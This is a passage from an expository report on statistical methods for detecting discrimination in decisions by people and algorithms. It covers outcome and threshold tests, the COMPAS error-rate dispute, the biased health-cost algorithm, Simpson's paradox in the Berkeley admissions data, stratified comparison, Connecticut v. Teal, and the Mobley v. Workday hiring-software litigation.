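The second screener marks down men's résumés and wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified men, yet its impact ratio is 1.00. The third treats men and women alike but makes many mistakes, passing 70% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones. Its errors narrow the gap between the two groups' pass rates, so it satisfies the four-fifths rule. An employer that looked only at the ratio would have reason to prefer either faulty screener to the perfect one.

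An investigator who knew how many applicants were qualified could tell these screeners apart. Usually nobody knows that number, so economists have looked for evidence in the outcomes of the people selected.

### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains his reasoning with loans. If a smaller share of minority applicants are creditworthy, their lower approval rate is weak evidence of discrimination. But Becker argued that if a lender holds everyone to the same standard, the minority borrowers it approves should repay as often as the white ones. If they repay more often, the lender has probably approved only exceptionally creditworthy minority applicants.

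The test is reversed for police searches. If searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

Becker's test can mislead because it compares averages. Suppose half of group A has a 60% chance of succeeding in a job and the other half has a 10% chance. In group B, half has a 90% chance and the other half has a 10% chance. An employer who knows these chances hires everyone whose chance is above 50%, which is half of each group. Among those hired, 60% of group A and 90% of group B succeed. By Becker's reasoning, the employer held group B to a higher standard, but the cutoff was 50% for both groups.

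Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A double standard affects people close to the bar, but the success rate averages over everyone who cleared it, including people far above it. In this example nobody is close to the bar, so an employer who required a 55% chance from group A and only 20% from group B would hire the same people. The success rates would suggest that this employer discriminated against group B, even though it was more lenient toward that group.

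Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) gave a reason to set the problem aside in policing. In their model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the effort of searching. If one type of driver carries contraband more often, officers search that type more and those drivers respond by carrying less, until all the types that officers search are equally likely to be carrying. Nobody they search is then far above the bar for a search, so the average success rate equals the bar.

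Simoiu and colleagues cite the objection that this model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. The model is also hard to apply to hiring or lending, where applicants cannot easily change their chance of success in response to the odds of selection.

### Estimating the bar

Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the bar with a threshold test, which assumes that an officer judges each stopped driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches when that chance exceeds the bar. The bar may differ by race. The test has three unknowns for each race in each police department: the average chance, how widely the chances vary, and the bar. The data include only two numbers for each, the share of stopped drivers who are searched and the share of searches that find contraband.

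With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and only 800 numbers to estimate them from, so many different answers would fit. The researchers assumed that the average and the spread each combine one component for the driver's race and one for the department, which reduces the unknowns to 606.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made from 2009 to 2014.

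| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated bar for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Becker's test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often than searches of white drivers. But officers searched Asian drivers least often, and the estimated threshold for searching them was close to the threshold for white drivers.

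In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite results about which drivers faced bias. Police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. By Becker's reasoning, the lower rate for white drivers means police were biased against them. The threshold test estimated that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

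Simoiu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the sight of suspected contraband, and about half of such searches succeed. These easy cases raise the average success rate but don't show how officers treat doubtful ones.

Still, nobody has observed an officer's threshold directly, and the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions. Sharad Goel, who helped design the threshold test, later acknowledged with Johann Gaebler that the data alone do not determine its results.

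### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, use only the selection rate and the success rate. They infer that a group faces a higher bar if its members are selected less often and those selected succeed more often. This robust test is inconclusive for the employer who hired half of group A and half of group B.

Suppose women receive fewer loans than men but repay them more often. The proof shows that the lender must have held women to a higher standard. If women were riskier borrowers overall and the lender held everyone to the same standard, the women it approved would not repay more often than the men. If women were safer borrowers overall, the same standard would not give them fewer loans.

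This argument assumes that the share of applicants who are women consistently rises or consistently falls from the riskiest applicants to the safest, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The assumption can fail when one group is much easier to judge than the other. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 draft gives an example in which a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone. The lender approves 50% of one group and 38% of another, and the borrowers' repayment rates are 62% and 67%, respectively. The robust test would wrongly find discrimination against the second group.

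Simoiu and colleagues had constructed a similar case and thought it "quite ordinary." Gaebler and Goel are more optimistic because they found the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the robust test almost always identified the right group when its result was conclusive. These findings are better evidence than an invented example, although Gaebler and Goel had to estimate people's risks from incomplete records.

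They then examined 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. Becker's test alone would have suggested bias against white people at about a third of the agencies. The California records were too incomplete to check the key assumption directly.

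The robust test is weakest when base rates differ widely. The group with the higher base rate may then have both the higher selection rate and the higher success rate, even if it faces moderate discrimination. This pattern makes the test inconclusive, which is not evidence of fair treatment.

The test also cannot distinguish a deliberate double standard from an inaccurate score. If a lender applies one cutoff to scores that overstate women's risk, women must be safer borrowers than men to be approved. The test therefore suits software, which can impose a double standard that nobody intended.

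### The COMPAS dispute

An officer's estimate of a driver's risk is hidden, but many AI systems give each person an explicit score. An auditor with access to the scores can check what they mean for each group. A 2016 dispute over a program called COMPAS showed that auditors can make this check and still disagree about whether the system is fair.

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

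| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people rated higher risk by COMPAS among those who were not rearrested. For Black defendants it is 805 ÷ (805 + 990), or 45%, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people rated lower risk among those who were rearrested. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows.

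Both sides had their arithmetic right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how the figures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who were rearrested. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 0.45, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 0.23, for white defendants.

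If the rating had meant the same for both groups, and COMPAS had missed the same share of future arrests in each, the second and third terms would be equal across the groups. The Black false positive rate would still be 1.6 times the white rate (1.06 ÷ 0.65). The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS identified a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

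Equalizing the error rates would create a different gap. If both groups had the error rates that ProPublica found for all defendants combined, 32% and 37%, then 67% of higher-risk Black defendants would be rearrested, compared with 56% of higher-risk white defendants. A judge would then have reason to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The score must be calibrated, meaning that among people with a given score, the predicted share reoffends in every group. Reoffenders must have the same average score in each group, and so must non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately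 requires coming close to one of those two cases. The result applies to human judgments as well as algorithms.

Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of a faulty model when base rates differ, but they can still matter to the people affected. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the program looks very different to defendants whom it wrongly classifies as future criminals. A judge needs a score that means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants a low chance of a high score, and which of these should take priority is not a mathematical question.

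The base rates may also be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing error inflated the two-year rearrest rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error also lowers the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. The conflict remains as long as the two groups' base rates differ.

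A more serious problem is that arrest rates can differ between groups that commit crimes equally often. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests would rate the first group as riskier on average, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate.

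Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make this objection to COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that a model adjusted for fairness may predict arrests less accurately without being any worse at predicting crime. This is a sound reason not to treat arrests as a true record of crime. But, as they point out, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can say how much of the difference in base rates is due to policing.

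### Patients with the same risk score

Investigators can learn more when they have a better measure of the outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. Their data covered nearly 50,000 patients of a large teaching hospital, according to Healthcare Dive.

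The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care and used it as a measure of their need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

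The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, they replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This swap raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Infra-marginality does not undermine the comparison, because the patients being compared are those at the cutoff.

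Selection rates alone would have been misleading. Only about 12% of the patients in the study were Black, so the algorithm selected Black patients at roughly one and a half times the white rate. An impact ratio would have made it look as if the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. An auditor would not have found the fault by checking the scores against costs either, since Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. The researchers found it because they also had a measure of illness.

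The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure. It probably understates the gap, because people with poor access to care may have illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

Chicago Booth Review reports that, after the study, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted both health and cost. That version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

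### Choosing the controls

To compare similar people, an investigator must decide which characteristics make them similar. Omitting a relevant one, such as an electrician's license, can make a fair system look biased. Including the wrong one can hide real bias, a problem Gaebler and Goel call included-variable bias. In their hypothetical example, police require less evidence for a search in neighborhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighborhood alike, so comparing only people from the same neighborhood would miss the bias.

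Suppose police stop 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods. In the first, 800 of them are Black and 200 are white, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Officers search 10% of each group in the first neighborhood and 2% of each group in the second, so overall they search 8.4% of the Black people and 3.6% of the white people. If an analyst controls for neighborhood, the gap disappears, but that clears the police only if they had equally good evidence for their searches in both places.

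Controlling for cost would have hidden the fault in the health algorithm in the same way. Controlling for criminal records can cause a similar problem. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher COMPAS score, after controlling for prior crimes, later rearrest, age and sex. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn, in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that the number of previous offenses can reflect racial bias in policing. If it does, controlling for prior crimes hid part of the disparity. But the regression may also have left out legitimate differences in risk, which would make the 45% too high.

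Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, propose a stricter rule. The analyst estimates each person's risk from all the available information, then compares people with the same estimated risk. Any other characteristic matters only as far as it predicts the outcome. A break in someone's employment history, for example, would explain a rejection only if people with such breaks performed worse in the job.

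This rule stops a defendant from simply adding more and more controls to make the disparity disappear. But someone must still choose which outcome to predict, and arrests and health costs were both poor choices.

No statistical method can determine which differences an institution may take into account. In the Apple Card investigation, the regulator chose the controls and did not publish them. At the lenders in the interview study, company teams largely made their own choices.

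US courts have a more open procedure. As Raghavan and Kim describe it, an employer that wants to attribute a gap to a difference in qualifications must produce evidence that the qualification matters for the job. This puts the burden on the party most likely to have the data.

### The data that would settle a gap

An investigator would ideally have each person's score and group, the cutoff, and an outcome measured equally well for everyone. The investigator would also need outcomes for people just below the cutoff, which employers and lenders rarely have because they don't see how the people they rejected would have performed.

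Academic publishing is an exception, since rejected papers often appear elsewhere. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studies submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that makes its reviews and rejected papers public. Of the 31,711 submissions with reviews from 2019 to 2025, it focuses on 10,416 borderline papers, for which the reviewers' scores did not settle the matter and a senior reviewer called an area chair had to decide.

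Among borderline papers with the same scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. If area chairs were holding these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than comparable papers from top institutions. The researchers looked at citations, novelty and where rejected papers were eventually published. None of their 27 tests, which covered institution, country and gender, showed convincing evidence of a higher standard.

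Yet reviewing at ICLR is supposed to be anonymous, and the gap appeared almost entirely among papers whose authors had already posted a public draft. It was 3.4 points for those papers and 0.2 for the rest. One explanation is that area chairs recognized the authors and treated a famous institution as a sign of quality.

Economists call this statistical discrimination. Chicago Booth Review gives the example of an employer who rejects a young woman because he thinks women are more likely than men to leave and start a family. If such a belief is accurate on average, the people or papers at the margin turn out equally well in both groups, and an outcome test shows no gap. The practice would still violate ICLR's rules, and it can violate employment law. Comparing papers with and without a public draft gave a clue that was missing from the outcomes, although authors who post drafts may differ in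 other ways. An auditor of a résumé screener could get stronger evidence by rerunning the same résumé with only the institution's name changed.

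## What happens when results are pooled

An investigator who has chosen suitable controls still has to decide which results to add together. A university's admissions figures combine the decisions of many departments, and a software vendor's figures may combine results from hundreds of employers. Pooling can produce a gap in outcomes that no single department is responsible for, or hide one that exists at every employer.

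### The Berkeley admissions figures

For the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.78. With this many applicants, chance was not a serious explanation for the gap.

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell of Berkeley looked for the departments responsible. Each of the 101 departments made its own admissions decisions, so discrimination by its committee should have appeared in its figures. The researchers excluded 16 departments that had no women applicants or had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six significantly fewer men.

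The textbook *Statistics*, by David Freedman, Robert Pisani and Roger Purves, gives figures for the six largest departments, with letters in place of their names.

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
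| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, and the other two admitted men at a rate only three or four percentage points higher. Yet when the six are pooled, the gap in favor of men is larger than in the university as a whole.

The direction changed because men and women applied to different departments. Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants, and about half of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. The other four departments admitted about a quarter of theirs. A group's overall rate is an average of the departments' rates, weighted by the share of the group that applied to each, so the women's rate depended almost entirely on departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

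Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. In its strict form, a pattern found in every subgroup vanishes or reverses when the subgroups are combined. The Berkeley data fit this definition only loosely, because departments C and E admitted men at slightly higher rates than women.

After accounting for where people applied, Bickel and his colleagues found a small but statistically significant advantage for women across the 85 departments. They concluded that the committees were fair on the whole and attributed the overall gap to earlier schooling and socialization, which steered women away from the mathematics that many of the less crowded departments required.

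The figures cannot fully support the first conclusion, because the researchers assumed that the men and women who applied to a given department were equally qualified. If only exceptional women applied to department A, its 82% admission rate for them could have been too low. The statistician William Kruskal used an invented example to show that splitting the data further can also change the result. In his example, departments treated men and women differently depending on whether they came from within the state, yet the department totals looked fair.

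The study also did not examine how the university divided its places among departments. A university that funds few places in the fields women choose will reject more women, even if every committee is impartial. Judging whether that counts as misbehavior would require examining the university's budget rather than the committees' decisions.

### A gap that disappears in the total

For an auditor of hiring software, the reverse danger is probably worse. Suppose a vendor supplies the same screening tool to two clients.

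| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 50 of 500 | 14 of 200 | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Client B | 300 of 500 | 336 of 800 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 350 of 1,000 | 350 of 1,000 | 35% | 35% | 1.00 |

At both clients, women's selection rate is 30% lower than men's, but the vendor could truthfully report that its tool selected men and women at identical rates overall. The pooled rates are equal because most of the women applied to client B, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. If each client had selected women at the men's rate, 500 women would have been selected instead of 350.

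More data would not help. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the pooled ratio would still be 1.00, and the vendor's claim would only look more secure. This matters in practice because New York City's rules allow some employers to rely on bias audits that pool data from several users of a tool. The same problem can arise over time, for example when a chatbot's error rate falls because its users have started asking easier questions.

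### Comparing within strata

The usual remedy is to compare men and women within each client or department (each a "stratum"), then combine the results. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the standard method for doing this in 1959, for studies of disease.

The method starts with the number of women each stratum would have selected if sex had made no difference. At client A, 64 of 700 applicants succeeded, or 9.1%. Applying that rate to the 200 women gives an expected 18.3, against an actual 14. At client B, the expected number is 391.4, against an actual 336. The auditor then adds up the shortfalls and compares the total with the variation that chance would produce:

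z = Σ(O − E) ÷ √ΣV

V = m × w × s × r ÷ [n² × (n − 1)]

Here O and E are the actual and expected numbers of women selected in a stratum, and V measures how much O would vary by chance. The stratum has n applicants, of whom m are men, w are women, s were selected and r were rejected.

| | Women selected | Expected | Shortfall | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 14 | 18.3 | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Client B | 336 | 391.4 | 55.4 | 76.9 |
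| Total | 350 | 409.7 | 59.7 | 88.8 |

The square root of 88.8 is about 9.4, so z is −6.3. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, which did not appear in the pooled figures. A companion formula combines the two impact ratios and gives the expected 0.70.

The pooled figures for the six Berkeley departments show 154 fewer women admitted than expected. Comparing within departments instead gives about 15 more than expected, an excess that chance could easily explain (z = 1.2).

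Stratified comparison also lets an auditor learn from decisions that are uninformative individually. Suppose 400 jobs each attract 25 men and 25 women, and each job goes to one of them. If sex made no difference, women would get about 200 of the jobs, with a standard deviation of 10. If they got only 170, z would be −3.

A combined result can still mislead when the gap runs in different directions across strata. If one client's process favors men and another's favors women by the same amount, the differences cancel. The method works best when the gap runs in the same direction everywhere, so an auditor should check the separate results before relying on the combined one. Dividing the data very finely, such as by job, office and month, may also leave many strata with applicants of only one sex. A job with only male applicants provides no evidence of how the employer treats women.

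### When splitting hides the bias

Splitting the data into strata is wrong when the process under investigation assigned people to those strata. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply to an employer whose software first sorts them into a priority queue and a standard queue. Recruiters then hire half of the priority queue and a tenth of the standard queue.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
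|---|---|---|---|
| Priority queue | 300 of 600 | 150 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Standard queue | 40 of 400 | 70 of 700 | 1.00 |
| Total | 340 of 1,000 | 220 of 1,000 | 0.65 |

As in the Berkeley figures, the gap here disappears within each stratum. But Berkeley's applicants chose their own departments, whereas the employer's software assigned people to queues. An auditor who compared only people in the same queue would remove the effect of those assignments and so clear the software. This is the same included-variable bias as in the neighborhood example, except that here the system itself creates the misleading variable.

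The right strata therefore depend on whose conduct is in question. If the complaint is about the recruiters, comparing applicants within each queue makes sense, because the recruiters did not assign applicants to queues. If it is about the software or the employer's whole process, the total across queues is the better guide.

This distinction is harder to apply when a platform also recommends jobs. If the platform shows women fewer of the openings that are easy to get, it reduces their chances even if men and women who apply for the same opening fare equally well. An auditor would have to start with the people who were looking for work, before the platform recommended any jobs to them.

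### Connecticut v. Teal

Results can also be pooled across the successive steps of one hiring process, as in the Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency held provisional promotions to supervisor but failed the written exam required to keep them. The state then chose from the candidates who had passed, using their past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority.

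| | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio for Black candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The exam failed the four-fifths rule, but the state pointed out that the process as a whole had favored Black candidates. The Court rejected this defense by a 5–4 vote. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects individuals' opportunity to compete. Promoting other Black candidates did not help those excluded by a possibly irrelevant exam, so the state had to show that the exam was related to the job.

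Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, argued that disparate impact claims are about how a group fares, so the group's final result should decide them. He also noted that an employer could get around the ruling by treating the test score as one factor in a single overall decision instead of using the test as a barrier, which would leave no separate step to challenge.

*Teal* limits the "bottom line" approach of the Uniform Guidelines. An agency may still decline to investigate an employer whose overall results are balanced, but a rejected applicant can challenge the step that caused the rejection.

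Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a process with two automated steps. A résumé screener passes 600 men and 420 women, and a skills test then passes 300 of each. The final impact ratio is 1.00, but the screener's is 0.70. The women who failed the screen could sue under *Teal*, and the employer would have to justify the screener.

The skills test passed 71% of the women who took it and 50% of the men, but it may still have been fair. If the screener held women to a higher standard, the women who got through would be stronger on average than the men, and an accurate test would pass a larger share of them. An auditor should therefore treat a late reversal like this as a reason to recheck the earlier step, although a second step that favored women would produce the same totals.

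Small gaps can also accumulate. If each of five automated steps in a hiring pipeline has an impact ratio of 0.95, every step easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold. An employer has to count applicants by group at each step as well as at the end.

Powell's workaround suits current software well because many tools produce a rank or score that a recruiter may consult or ignore, so no applicant formally fails. A low score may still keep a recruiter from opening an application, but an auditor can't calculate a pass rate for that step without records of what the recruiter saw.

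### Sixty jobs on one platform

Public data on commercial hiring tools are rare, but one study examined data from pymetrics, a platform that assesses candidates' soft skills with a 25-minute behavioral test. Over 18 months in 2019 and 2020, 26 North American employers commissioned models for 60 jobs. The company trained each model on at least 50 successful employees in that job, and the model recommended candidates who scored above the 50th percentile. The platform was designed to deploy only models that met the four-fifths threshold in testing before deployment.

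The models then assessed about 400,000 real candidates.

| Comparison | Models | Average impact ratio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white candidates | 52 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic and white candidates | 56 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Women and men | 60 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The researchers also compared candidates who used accommodations for colorblindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found average ratios between 1.00 and 1.06. They concluded that a model built to reduce disparate impact does reduce it.

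They calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority candidates. This avoids the error in the two-client example, where the vendor added up the applicants first. But in the average, a model that favors one group can still offset a model that disadvantages it. If the 52 ratios for Black candidates followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, about five would fall below 0.80, and the platform's good average would not help Black applicants for those jobs.

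The ratios also depend on the generous cutoff. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white candidates and 46.5% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.93, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If an employer interviewed only candidates who scored high enough to be in the top 10% of white candidates, the ratio would fall to about 0.85. At the top 1%, it would be about 0.79. The study measured the platform's recommendations, not whom employers interviewed or hired.

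The researchers worked for pymetrics, and one was a co-founder. This gave them access to data that outsiders rarely see, but they also had a commercial interest in the result and knew which comparisons would look good. Their figures are reasonable evidence that this platform's models usually recommended women and minority candidates at similar rates to men and white candidates, but weak evidence about other vendors, especially those that do not screen their models for disparities before deployment. The impact ratios also did not cover age, which is central to the largest lawsuit over hiring software.

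### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject.

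A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. BIN 1340 cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Among so many applicants, some would be rejected 100 times under almost any system. The plaintiffs' claim so depends on how applicants over 40 fare as a group, and on whether a court will let them combine results from many employers.

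Judge Rita Lin allowed this in May 2025 by certifying a preliminary "collective" of applicants aged 40 and over, so other people could receive notice of the age claim and choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for preliminary certification as a "low bar." Mobley had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, but did not yet have to prove them.

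In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to everyone in the collective. Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features off. Lin replied that the collective included only people whose applications the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. An applicant would not belong if the software had merely applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet might.

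Workday also argued that the effect of one feature would vary with each employer's existing workforce. Lin thought this was normal in a large disparate impact case, because the effect usually differs between units of an organization and is absent in some. She cited *Ellis v. Costco*, in which Costco's expert wanted to analyze promotions region by region and pointed to regions with no evidence of discrimination. The court accepted a nationwide analysis, partly because top management set Costco's promotion practices.

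The comparison with Costco is imperfect because Costco was one employer promoting its own staff, while Workday's customers are separate companies with their own recruiters. But an identical model installed at many companies may be more uniform than the judgment of many managers at one company. How well the comparison holds depends on what the "system" is. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that the court mostly used the phrase "AI recommendation system" without defining it, although the case involves several tools.

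On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could bring claims under California law even for jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let a disability claim proceed, which alleges that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

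The June ruling also affects the argument about pooling. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that, under California law, a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If Workday is liable for its own conduct, there is more reason to examine that conduct across all its customers. Lin decided only whether the claims could go ahead, so the plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday acted as an employer's agent.

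Other rulings that summer were mixed. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, attorney-client privilege allows Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. The company told reporters that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot use that data to check this claim. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

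In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. People who fit the definition of a class generally belong to it automatically, whereas members of the age collective have to opt in. More than 15,000 had opted in by November 10, when Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the collective.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says the three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately:

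- **Candidate Skills Match** compares a résumé with a job posting.
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits an opening.
- **Fetch** finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people who joined the collective, and that a court could judge its role only one job at a time.

These objections are strongest against combining results from different features. A gap produced by Spotlight is not evidence about Candidate Skills Match if the two use different models, and an average over both could hide a fault in either. The objections are weaker when the results come from employers that used the same feature. Jobs differ, which is a reason to compare older and younger applicants within each job before adding up the results, as in the example of the 400 jobs. Employers' settings could still affect the gap,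 and an analyst could check whether it changed with them.

In an argument that resembles a controlled comparison, Workday says 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. But most applications fail with or without AI, and people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the software was not responsible, though it does show that the applicants' experiences alone cannot establish that it was.

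A better comparison would measure the age gap at jobs with the feature switched on and at similar jobs with it off. If older applicants advanced at 0.70 times the younger applicants' rate with the feature and 0.95 times without it, the software would be the likely cause. If the ratio were 0.70 in both, the more likely cause would be the employers or the applicant pool. Because employers that adopt AI may differ from those that don't, the best evidence would come from the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

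Nobody appears to have made that comparison in the case so far. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. In her 2025 order, Lin suggested using graduation years or work experience as a proxy for age. That could work for many applicants, although some leave old dates off their résumés and others graduate late.

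On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request for class certification and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that breaking it up would turn it into individual suits. Each applicant could still try to use statistics about other people, but would have to obtain and analyze the data without the collective's shared resources.

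## People and outcomes missing from the data

The plaintiffs suing Workday could not show how older applicants fared, because the data they obtained did not include age. Analysts of AI systems often face similar gaps. They may lack facts about people a system turned down or people who never dealt with it, and collecting more of the same data does not supply those facts.

### How rejected people would have done

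Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed in the job. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome needed to check a prediction exists only for people the system selected.

Suppose a résumé screener passes 200 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 160 do well. If 40 of the 800 rejected applicants would also have done well, the screener missed a fifth of the good applicants. If 300 would have done well, it missed nearly two-thirds. The employer's records would be the same in both cases. Outcome tests avoid this problem by comparing only the people who were selected, so they cannot show how many good applicants a system rejects.

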